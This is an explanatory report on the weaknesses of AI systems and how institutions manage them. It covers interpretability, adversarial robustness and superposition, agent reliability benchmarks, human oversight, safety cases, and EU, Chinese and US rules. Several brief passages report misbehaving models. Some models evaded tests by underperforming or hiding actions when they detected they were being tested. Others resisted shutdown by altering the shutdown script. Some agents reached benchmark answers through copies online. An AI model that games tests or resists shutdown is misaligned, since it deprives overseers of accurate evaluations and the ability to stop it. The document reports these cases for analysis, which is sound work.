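Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that society applies a double standard if it accepts the stated reasons of judges and loan officers but demands to see the inner workings of a machine. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the reasons people give for their decisions may leave out a prejudice they are unaware of. The researchers would require machines' decisions to come with the kind of reasons that people give one another.

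The Loomis case shows how opaque a human decision can be. At sentencing, the judge listed the risk scores among his reasons for ruling out probation. He later said that they had made no difference, and nobody could test this by having him sentence Loomis again without having seen them. Northpointe could have run COMPAS again with one answer changed and seen exactly how the score responded. Machines are easier to test in this way, which is a reason to expect more of them. Asking a machine for something a person could not provide is not a double standard if providing it takes little effort.

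### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can check accuracy in a given setting. Researchers can give a drug to a random half of a group of patients and see who recovers. But a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a court that imprisons someone cannot see whether that person would have offended if released. In Houston, there was no agreed measure of good teaching to compare the scores with. London's argument is strong where results arrive quickly and for everyone, but weak where the decision prevents anyone from seeing the result.

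The need for an explanation also depends on whether the parties' interests align. A doctor and a patient usually want the same outcome, and the patient can refuse the treatment. A lender may profit from a rule that treats a particular borrower badly, and the borrower cannot opt out of being refused a loan. Evidence that a system is accurate on average may satisfy someone who shares the aims of those who run it, but it is much less reassuring to someone who doesn't.

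An appeal to a human can make up for a poor explanation, but only if the human has the information and the authority to overrule the machine. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk assessment like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because the program may not take every relevant circumstance into account. Staff can recognise those cases only if they know something about the person beyond the score. As Zerilli and colleagues point out, the reviewer may have hidden biases too, but a reviewer can listen to an argument that the form's designers did not foresee, and can be told to answer it in writing.

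### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a simple table of points and lends to anyone who gets at least 55. It refuses an applicant who scores 49. Her file shows two missed payments, but one of them belongs to another customer with the same name.

| | Her file | Points | Points with the correct record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 40 | 40 |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | +48 | +48 |
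| Existing debts | €9,000 | −18 | −18 |
| Missed payments | 2 (in fact 1) | −16 | −8 |
| Postcode with many defaults | yes | −5 | −5 |
| Total | | 49 | 57 |

The bank might send her a list of the factors that counted against her: debts, missed payments and postcode. If the list includes the values in her file, she can spot the second missed payment and challenge it. If it names only the factors, she may think of the payment she did miss and accept the refusal. Either way, she doesn't learn that the mistake cost her the loan, or how much debt she would otherwise have to pay off to get it.

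The bank might instead tell her what would have changed the result, which is the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested. With €3,000 less debt, she would have scored 55 and received the loan. This is true and she can act on it, but it could lead her to spend €3,000 to make up for someone else's missed payment. An extra €300 of income a month, or one fewer missed payment, would also have got her the loan. The bank chooses which of these to mention, and only the last would lead her to the error. The advice can also go out of date if the bank changes its table before she applies again.

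The list of factors includes the postcode, but neither message shows whether the penalty for it is justified. She would have scored 54 without the penalty, which would not have changed her outcome, but removing it would change the outcome for anyone who scores between 50 and 54 with it. Those people may be disproportionately from one ethnic group.

Finally, the bank could send her evidence that its system is accurate. It knows how many of its borrowers repay, but not how many of the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a random sample of people with scores near hers. Suppose 80 per cent of them repay, and the bank earns €1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses €6,000 on each that is not. It would lose an average of €400 per loan, so it has a sound business reason to refuse people with such scores, even though most of them would repay. This evidence justifies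 the bank's rule without showing that the applicant was a bad risk, and it cannot reveal the mistake in her file. But if the bank broke the figures down by postcode, a regulator could see whether the penalty was justified, which an explanation of her own decision could not show.

The most useful reply to this applicant tells her what data is in her file and what changes would have altered the result, and gives her access to an employee who can correct the record. European law comes close to providing this. The Court of Justice treats the right to check one's own data as separate from the right to an explanation, so she could demand both.

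Most of this would still be possible if the bank replaced its table with a neural network. The bank could run the network again with a lower debt or a corrected record, and still count how many borrowers repaid. The list of factors would become less reliable, because the share that a post-hoc method gives to each factor depends on choices such as the baseline. The postcode penalty, which anyone can see in the table, would also be harder to find. In a network it might vary with income and debt, and a regulator would have to run thousands of applications with different postcodes to measure it.

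## Do the three weaknesses share a cause, and do they shrink as models improve?

If a bank replaced its points table with a neural network, the model would be hard to interpret and might also misjudge unusual applicants while reporting high confidence. If these three weaknesses share a cause, a single change in how engineers train models might reduce them all; otherwise, the bank could infer little about the others from progress on one.

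### Robust networks are easier to read

An image network's gradient shows how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the score for a class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe how Santurkar and colleagues followed this gradient, altering a picture step by step to raise the score for a chosen class. With an ordinary network, the result was a grainy version of the original picture, but with an adversarially trained network it looked like the chosen class. Kaur and colleagues saw the same effect with randomized smoothing, so it does not depend on adversarial training.

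The constructed task with one strong feature and 10,000 faint ones suggests an explanation. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights. A classifier that relies on the faint features spreads its weight over 10,000 inputs that are almost pure noise, so its gradient means nothing to a person. The robust classifier has one large weight, on the strong feature. In photographs, the features that survive an attack are probably mostly shapes that people can see. For deep networks this is only an informal argument. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) describes the mechanism as still unclear and proposes that it depends on resistance to changes that make an image unlike any real picture.

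Experiments support the link in both directions. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have gradients that match human perception and found that they resisted attacks significantly better. But *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks trained only against very small changes to their inputs can have readable gradients without being very robust.

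A readable gradient also provides limited interpretability because, like a saliency map, it highlights pixels without showing how the network uses them.

### Does superposition make networks fragile?

Superposition might cause adversarial examples as well as opacity. Suppose a layer stores 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, so that two features typically overlap by about 0.03. An attacker picks 1,000 unrelated features whose directions lean towards "dog" and activates each at a strength of 0.05. Together they add 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.03, or 1.5, to the reading for "dog", more than a real dog at strength 1 would. If the directions leaned at random, the total would typically be about 0.05. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the network can safely ignore the small readings caused by overlap unless an attacker aligns them.

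Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze this information through a layer with fewer neurons than there are classes. The researchers proved that the most effective small change to the input is

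`δ ∝ Wᵀ (w_k − w_j)`

W is the matrix that carries the input into the narrow layer, w_j is the direction for the current class and w_k is the direction for the class the attacker wants. The attacker changes each input in proportion to how well its direction aligns with the direction from the current class to the target class. Attacks found by ordinary search pointed in almost the same direction as this predicted change, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random directions score 0. When the layer had as many neurons as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

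The arrangement of features also determined whether an attack on one network worked on another. Attacks transferred 98 per cent of the time when patterns in the data forced different networks into nearly the same arrangement, but only 5 per cent of the time when the data left the arrangement free.

The account fits real image networks less well. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. When this layer had two neurons for ten classes, overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons the correlation was 0.16, but attacks still succeeded, so they exploited something else. The two-neuron networks also classified images poorly, with 58.7 per cent accuracy against 89.3 per cent for the ten-neuron networks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition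 is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In small networks storing up to 100 features in 20 neurons, more superposition meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, an image network, they could test only whether making the network more robust reduces superposition, because nobody has a way to change superposition there and measure the effect on robustness. They also had to measure superposition indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer they examined, attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features as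 ordinary ones.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers a reason for the effect of adversarial training. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones to store, and adversarial training made them drop exactly the 70 faint ones. But the design almost guarantees this result. The attacker could change the input by a total of roughly 1, while no faint feature exceeded 0.2, so an attack could swamp any of them. The test shows that a network will give up features an attacker can overwrite, but not that the features in photographs divide so clearly into strong and faint.

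The strongest evidence against superposition as the general cause comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used sparse autoencoders to count a layer's effective features:

`F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)`

Here p_i is feature i's share of the layer's total activity. F is three when three features have equal shares, and close to one when one of them accounts for nearly all the activity. The amount of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so three equal features in two neurons give 1.5.

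Adversarial training did not always lower this feature count. The count fell by up to 60 per cent in tasks with ten classes but as much as doubled in tasks with two. Networks with eight units lost features whatever the task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. Some networks became more robust while packing in more features, which should not happen if superposition makes them fragile. The ResNet18 result fits these findings, since that network had to distinguish 1,000 classes and Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features on a hard task. Both teams rely on sparse autoencoders, which can reconstruct activations well even when most of the features they find are wrong.

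### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar inputs

A linear model becomes more confident the further an input lies from the boundary between two classes. An input with a score of 2 gets a probability of 88 per cent, and one twice as far from the boundary, with a score of 4, gets 98 per cent, even if the training data contain nothing near it. Deep networks consist largely of nearly linear parts, so they can extrapolate in the same way. The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested avoids the problem, but it performs badly when inputs vary in ordinary ways.

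Experiments have shown the drop in reliability in some settings. In the study of small language models trained to predict their own accuracy, confidence tracked accuracy on familiar questions but drifted towards tracking only consistency as questions became less familiar. The explanation, that training constrains confidence only near the training data, is an argument rather than an experimental finding.

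The same argument might apply to all three weaknesses. Training lowers average error on the examples it has, and nothing in that goal requires stable answers or honest confidence on other inputs, or internal steps that people can follow. This conjecture is reasonable, but to test it, researchers would have to change the training goal and see whether robustness, calibration and readability all changed together. The gradient experiments come closest to such a test, but they cover only robustness and one modest kind of readability, in image networks.

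### Fifteen models on repeated tasks

Even without a common cause, the weaknesses could shrink together as models improve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that another team had checked for errors.

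Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, injected faults into a fifth of the calls to outside tools and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

They measured outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

`(2p − 1)²`

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. An agent that solves a task in half its runs scores 0, and one that solves it always or never scores 1. Four successes in five give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

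| Dimension | Metrics | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, same cost | Outcomes vary between runs for all models; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Close to the maximum for failures and formats; large differences between models for rewording |
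| Predictability | Calibration, telling successes from failures, and a score combining the two | Calibration clearly better in recent models; telling successes from failures no better on GAIA |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, severity of breaches | Fewer breaches in recent models; wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues left out safety so that good results elsewhere could not hide a rare disaster. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

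Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, scores 15 agents across the two benchmarks. Their accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 per cent and their reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy and reliability are closely correlated (about 0.92), but an agent that is ten percentage points more accurate is, on average, only about 0.03 more reliable.

Even that overstates the progress, because part of the reliability score rises automatically with accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports 90 per cent confidence scores 0.43 if it solves 30 per cent of its tasks and 0.83 if it solves 80 per cent, without having learned anything about its own limits. The AUC, which measures whether agents are more confident when they succeed, shows much less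 progress. No agent exceeds 0.75, and the most accurate one scores 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

The consistency score has the opposite problem, since an agent that fails every time gets a high score. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. This may help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

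The study left out adversarial attacks, so an agent with a robustness score of 0.95 might still obey an instruction planted in an email. It also used only one set of supporting software per benchmark and had GPT-4o, an older model, judge safety. The newest models on the Princeton dashboard, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were all clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers, for example through copies online, and blocked the routes it knew of.

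### What newer models do better

Later tests suggest that the strongest models fail more predictably. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that involve long chains of calls to other software, with five attempts at each task. Even the weakest model solved 85.4 per cent of the tasks at least once, but the share solved in all five attempts ranged from 42.2 to 86.1 per cent. Requiring five successes instead of averaging the attempts lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 26.3 points, but lowered the leading models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 points.

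If a model had a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, it would solve only 59 per cent of them five times running. The leading models solved nearly as many tasks five times running as they did on average, so they must have been solving nearly the same tasks each time. A company can test in advance for tasks that a model consistently fails and send those to a person. Unlike Princeton's consistency score, this measure gives no credit for failing every time, which is probably one reason why it improves so much more with capability.

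Harder work brings the inconsistency back. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests programming in unfamiliar codebases, also gave each model five attempts per task:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full marks | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full marks at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full marks all five times | 9 | 15 |

Opus 5.5 was slightly better on average, but it succeeded every time on only a fifth of the tasks it could solve, compared with two-fifths for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who can check several attempts would do better with Opus 5.5, while someone who gets only one attempt would do better with Astra. Averages can hide such differences. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that scores changed on 18 to 46 per cent of repeated tasks, depending on the model, yet each model's average across all tasks moved by no more than 0.03.

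Inconsistency can also serve as a warning. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) used disagreement between repeated answers to decide when an agent should decline to act, which made agents more reliable across the benchmarks and models it tested. The method cannot catch an agent that makes the same mistake in every answer.

Changes in an agent's surroundings remain a bigger problem. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares plain versions of tasks with versions that add several hazards. The five strongest models' scores fell from 92.9 to 46.3 per cent, while the five weakest lost 24.5 points, partly because they started with lower scores. Most of the loss came from models being unable to solve the hazardous tasks, not from solving them inconsistently. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 per cent of the plain tasks in one attempt, but only 44 per cent of the hazardous ones even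 with the best of four attempts counted. Newer models may still cope better, since GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the plain tasks and first on the hazardous ones.

### New methods or better engineering?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks will not become dependable until engineers combine them with symbolic reasoning. Zhang and colleagues called for a similar combination in their proposal for a third generation of AI. The Princeton team took a narrower position in 2026, writing that "scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem". It called for changes to training and architecture aimed directly at reliability, which would not require giving up neural networks. The team thinks calibration and safety have improved while consistency has lagged, probably because developers worked on the first two and not the third. Outsiders cannot check this because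 the companies keep their training methods secret.

Agarwal and Jain (2026) argue in *FIRE* for engineering around a model without changing it. They work for Failproof AI, a vendor in this field. Their software watches an agent for situations that have led to failure before, then gives it a specific instruction or blocks an action. On 87 programming tasks, it raised the share that GPT-5.6 Sol solved in both of two attempts from 64.4 to 73.6 per cent. The share solved at least once changed by only 1.2 points, so the software mostly made Sol more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. They also report that a cheaper model with the software beat Sol without it, by 71.4 to 64.3 per cent, but that is a difference of one task out of 14.

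This kind of engineering works where a model already succeeds some of the time. It helps less with the hazardous tasks, because most losses there came from tasks that models failed on every attempt. Those tasks need a more capable model, a simpler environment or a different method.

There is also little evidence that fixing these weaknesses requires a different method. Google's models began guessing much less within a year without a new kind of AI, although image classifiers have become more robust only slowly. If present methods are the obstacle, a system that works differently should do better on the same tasks. But the alternatives so far, such as language models with very few connections, have been too small or too inefficient for a fair comparison.

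Superposition could support either side of this dispute. Gorton and Lewis warn that if it is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network would always have to give up capacity to become robust. But the wide networks that Bereska and colleagues trained became more robust while keeping more features, which suggests that a large enough network can avoid this tradeoff. Size also matters in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, under which robust models need far more parameters than fitting the data requires. Scale could therefore help in principle but still be impractical, as it would be for CIFAR-10 if the estimate of 3,000 years of computation is even roughly right.

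## How do institutions use AI that still has these weaknesses?

Hospitals, lenders and transport companies already use AI, so they have to manage its weaknesses now rather than wait for larger models or better training to remove them. They can limit where a system acts, pass its uncertain cases to people, have outsiders test and monitor it, and document the evidence that it is safe enough for a particular job.

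### Limiting where a system acts

A robot arm's envelope is the space it can reach, which factories fence off to keep people out. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, extends the idea to AI. Some useful systems depend on models that nobody can interpret, and a transparency requirement would ban them. Robbins would instead confine such systems to small environments, physical or virtual, where they can do their job without harming people. Setting the boundary requires knowing a system's training data, inputs, function, outputs and limits, but not how its parameters produce an answer.

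Suppose a hospital buys a model trained on adult chest X-rays taken on fixed machines. The hospital uses it only to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, and a simple program rejects X-rays of children and X-rays from portable machines. Rejecting these prevents two kinds of distribution shift. Using the model only to set the reading order also limits the harm from its remaining errors, because a radiologist still reads every X-ray, though sometimes too late.

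Envelopment works best when something simpler than the model can check the boundary. A map is enough to keep a driverless taxi off freeways, but the taxi depends on the same software that failed to recognise construction zones in Waymo's cars to avoid a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. TC260's first framework had a similar rule that AI systems should not provide services beyond a preset scope. A general-purpose chatbot has hardly any preset scope, so a company usually has to envelop the product it builds around the model, for example by limiting which files and accounts the model can reach.

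### Handing uncertain cases to people

If a model's confidence is well calibrated, an organisation can let it decide the easy cases and send the rest to staff. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 small claims. A wrong decision costs €500 on average, a review by a person costs €20, and reviewers are wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the model has a probability p of being right, letting it decide costs (1 − p) × 500 on average. Giving the claim to a person costs 20 + 0.05 × 500, or €45. The insurer should therefore hand a claim over when

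`(1 − p) × 500 > 45`

which means whenever the model's confidence is below 91 per cent.

| Model's confidence | Claims | Model's errors | Cost if the model decides | Cost if a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 14 | €7,000 | €31,500 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | €10,000 | €9,000 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | €20,000 | €4,500 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 74 | €37,000 | €45,000 |

Dividing the work by this rule costs €20,500, far less than leaving everything to the model or to the staff. The saving depends on calibration, because reviewers never see the errors the model makes with high confidence. If the model is right on only 90 per cent of the claims to which it gives 98 per cent confidence, that group costs €35,000 and the total rises to €48,500, more than if staff had decided every claim.

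The calculation also assumes that reviewers judge each claim independently, but in practice they often see the model's answer first. If they catch only half of the model's 60 errors in the claims they review, the total is €28,000. If they catch one error in ten, it is €40,000, and the insurer would have done better without any reviewers.

A large Swedish trial shows that dividing the work between AI and radiologists can succeed. In Sweden's breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 106,000 women assigned at random either to that procedure or to one in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores and one read the others. This cut readings by 44 per cent. Radiologists found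 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and the rates of false alarms were similar. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the programme never relied on the AI alone.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Many laws simply require a person to oversee the system. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded from the existing evidence that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the people assigned to oversee them.

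Later experiments mostly support Green. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Clinicians who also saw which parts of the X-ray the biased model had used were hardly more accurate, although this should have exposed the fault.

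Experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was right, radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 20 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 45 per cent.

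Training people to use AI does not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging AI output. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained planted errors in half of the cases scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for doctors whose advice contained none. The trial was small, but all three studies controlled which advice was wrong, so their results concern people's reactions and do not go out of date when models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, which probably gives reviewers less reason to look for them.

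Human oversight works under some conditions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both where people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. This suggests sending people the cases they judge best. These are not always the cases the model is least sure about, since a blurred scan, for example, may be too hard for both.

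Reviewers also need time and information. In IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise*, Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on responsible AI, says oversight becomes "symbolic" when people are overloaded or badly informed. That is a practitioner's opinion, but any organisation can test it on its own staff by planting known errors in the cases they review and counting how many they catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that adds images of fictional weapons to some scans. Green similarly proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and then get public approval.

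### Outside tests and monitoring in use

The limits of an operating envelope and the threshold for handing cases over both depend on performance figures, which usually come from the developer. When researchers in Michigan tested Epic's first sepsis model, it performed worse than Epic had reported. Outside testing is therefore the main protection when nobody can tell from inspecting a model whether it relies on a shortcut.

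Governments have started to build systems for such tests. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published proposals under which the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing during training, before release and in use. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also describes two laws already signed, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. In China, an official involved in the national framework described a combination of companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Another official said there was still no regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails, according to China National Radio's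 *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

Pre-release tests have become less dependable. TC260's version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that lowered their performance or concealed actions after detecting they were being tested. Even when a model doesn't change its behaviour during a test, the test covers only the conditions the testers thought of, so organisations also need to measure errors after release.

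Monitoring takes more work than many people expect, because a small sample can't reliably show that a model has got worse. Suppose a hospital checks 50 of a model's outputs each month, and the model normally gets 5 per cent wrong. If the error rate doubles, the hospital should find about five errors in a month instead of two or three. But it would also find five or more in about one month in ten if the rate hadn't changed. If it checks 200 outputs, a doubled rate produces about 20 errors, and an unchanged rate would produce 20 or more less than once in 200 months. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each output, which is impossible for a refused loan because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

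The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan such monitoring. Since July 2026 they no longer have to follow a European Commission template for the plan, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This saves paperwork but will make providers' results harder to compare.

### Arguing in writing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. The operator has to justify the system's safety rather than work through a regulator's list of rules. This approach suits AI because nobody can list in advance every way an opaque model might fail.

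A hospital's main claim about a chatbot that books appointments might be that it will not delay urgent care. To support this, the hospital argues that the chatbot can only read and change bookings, and that a filter sends any message about symptoms to a nurse. As evidence, it reports that the filter missed three of 2,000 test messages. An assessor can then challenge each step, for instance by asking whether the test included messages in the languages that patients speak. If patients send 10,000 messages about symptoms a year, the filter would miss 15 at the same rate, so the hospital must also explain what protects the patients who sent them.

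AI companies have begun to use the method for their most capable models. Under the third version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind reviews safety cases before releasing certain models (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). These reviews now also cover large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must similarly use defined risk tiers with safety margins to decide whether the risks are acceptable before they continue development or release a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

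Safety cases are prone to bias because their writers want them to succeed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that its safety case had missed serious hazards, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. AI companies are open to the same bias, and outsiders can see less of their evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that companies carry out their published safety frameworks unevenly and that outsiders struggle to verify whether they keep these commitments.

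### How the rules turn weaknesses into duties

Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's AI Act address the three weaknesses most directly, by setting legal duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires that organisations using a system can interpret its output, and that the instructions state how accurate and robust the system is and what could affect this. This duty is separate from the explanation that a person affected by a decision may claim. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. For some biometric identification, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, including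 protection against poisoned data and adversarial examples.

These EU AI Act rules do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their makers significantly change the design, although systems intended for public authorities face a stricter rule. A company that sells a credit-scoring model in November 2027 therefore has a reason to leave it unchanged, even if an update would make it more robust.

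China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in 2025, was voluntary guidance. Its technical measures included improving explainability, adversarial training, watermarks on AI output and kill switches, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It added more than 30 measures for particular stages of a system's life, such as the ability to return to an earlier version during development. Sheehan and Singer note that people were to keep the power to make final decisions. Version 3.0 has since replaced it and is also voluntary, but a law professor told 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a standard when supervising companies.

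The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Companies that follow it organise their risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | China's framework 2.0 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Guidance | Voluntary |
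| Robustness | Resist errors, faults and attacks | Adversarial training | Document how far results hold outside the test conditions |
| Uncertainty | Declare accuracy; let people override the system | People keep the final decision; kill switches | Show that the system is valid and reliable |
| Interpretability | Let users interpret the output | Improve explainability | Explain the model and interpret its output in context |

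### Which duties can anyone measure?

Accuracy is the easiest of these duties to check, if everyone agrees on the test data. Testers can also use a standard attack such as AutoAttack to measure an image classifier's robustness to changes of a fixed size. They can check a kill switch by using it, though TC260 cites reports of models that kept running after a shutdown instruction by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Calibration can also be measured, but none of the three EU articles mentions it. A provider could declare 90 per cent accuracy and comply with the accuracy duty even if its system reported 99 per cent confidence in every wrong answer.

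Other duties have no agreed test. Nobody has defined the full set of changes a language model should be robust to. There is no standard score for whether users can interpret an output, and post-hoc explanations of the same decision can differ depending on the baseline chosen. TC260's first framework called for explanations that accurately reflect how a system reaches its results, which researchers cannot yet provide for a large neural network. Institutions could measure human oversight by planting errors, but none of the three texts sets a share that reviewers must catch. Under NIST's framework, organisations should at least document the risks they cannot measure.

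When regulators do set numerical requirements, they tend to choose things that are easy to count. TC260's 2024 technical document on generative AI required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The translators of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

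The EU delayed its rules partly to wait for technical standards, but according to Legal 500, the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are finished. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only bought time. Her objection is fair for robustness and interpretability, because a company cannot show that it has met a duty that nobody knows how to test. It is weaker for the duty to declare accuracy, which hospitals and banks can measure now.

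### Do such rules accept defective technology?

Critics can also make the opposite objection, that these rules accept systems known to be faulty. If a model invents facts or fails on unfamiliar inputs, they argue, a regulator should keep it out of hospitals and courts instead of requiring a warning in the instructions. TC260's version 3.0 acknowledges that decisions based on statistics cannot be absolutely reliable. Green's finding supports the objection, since a reviewer who catches few errors mainly makes the system look supervised.

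Defenders reply that engineers in other fields routinely use parts that can fail. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single sensor is nearly that reliable. But if each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. The designer needs to know the failure rates and that the failures are unrelated.

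For most AI systems, neither is known. Adding a second neural network may help little, because an input that fools one often fools another trained on similar data. A company also can't establish a very low failure rate by testing. If a system runs for n hours without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation regulators ran into this problem with ordinary software long ago, and do not accept a failure rate as proof that software is safe. Instead, engineers trace every requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. They can't do that with a neural network, because its parameters don't correspond to requirements.

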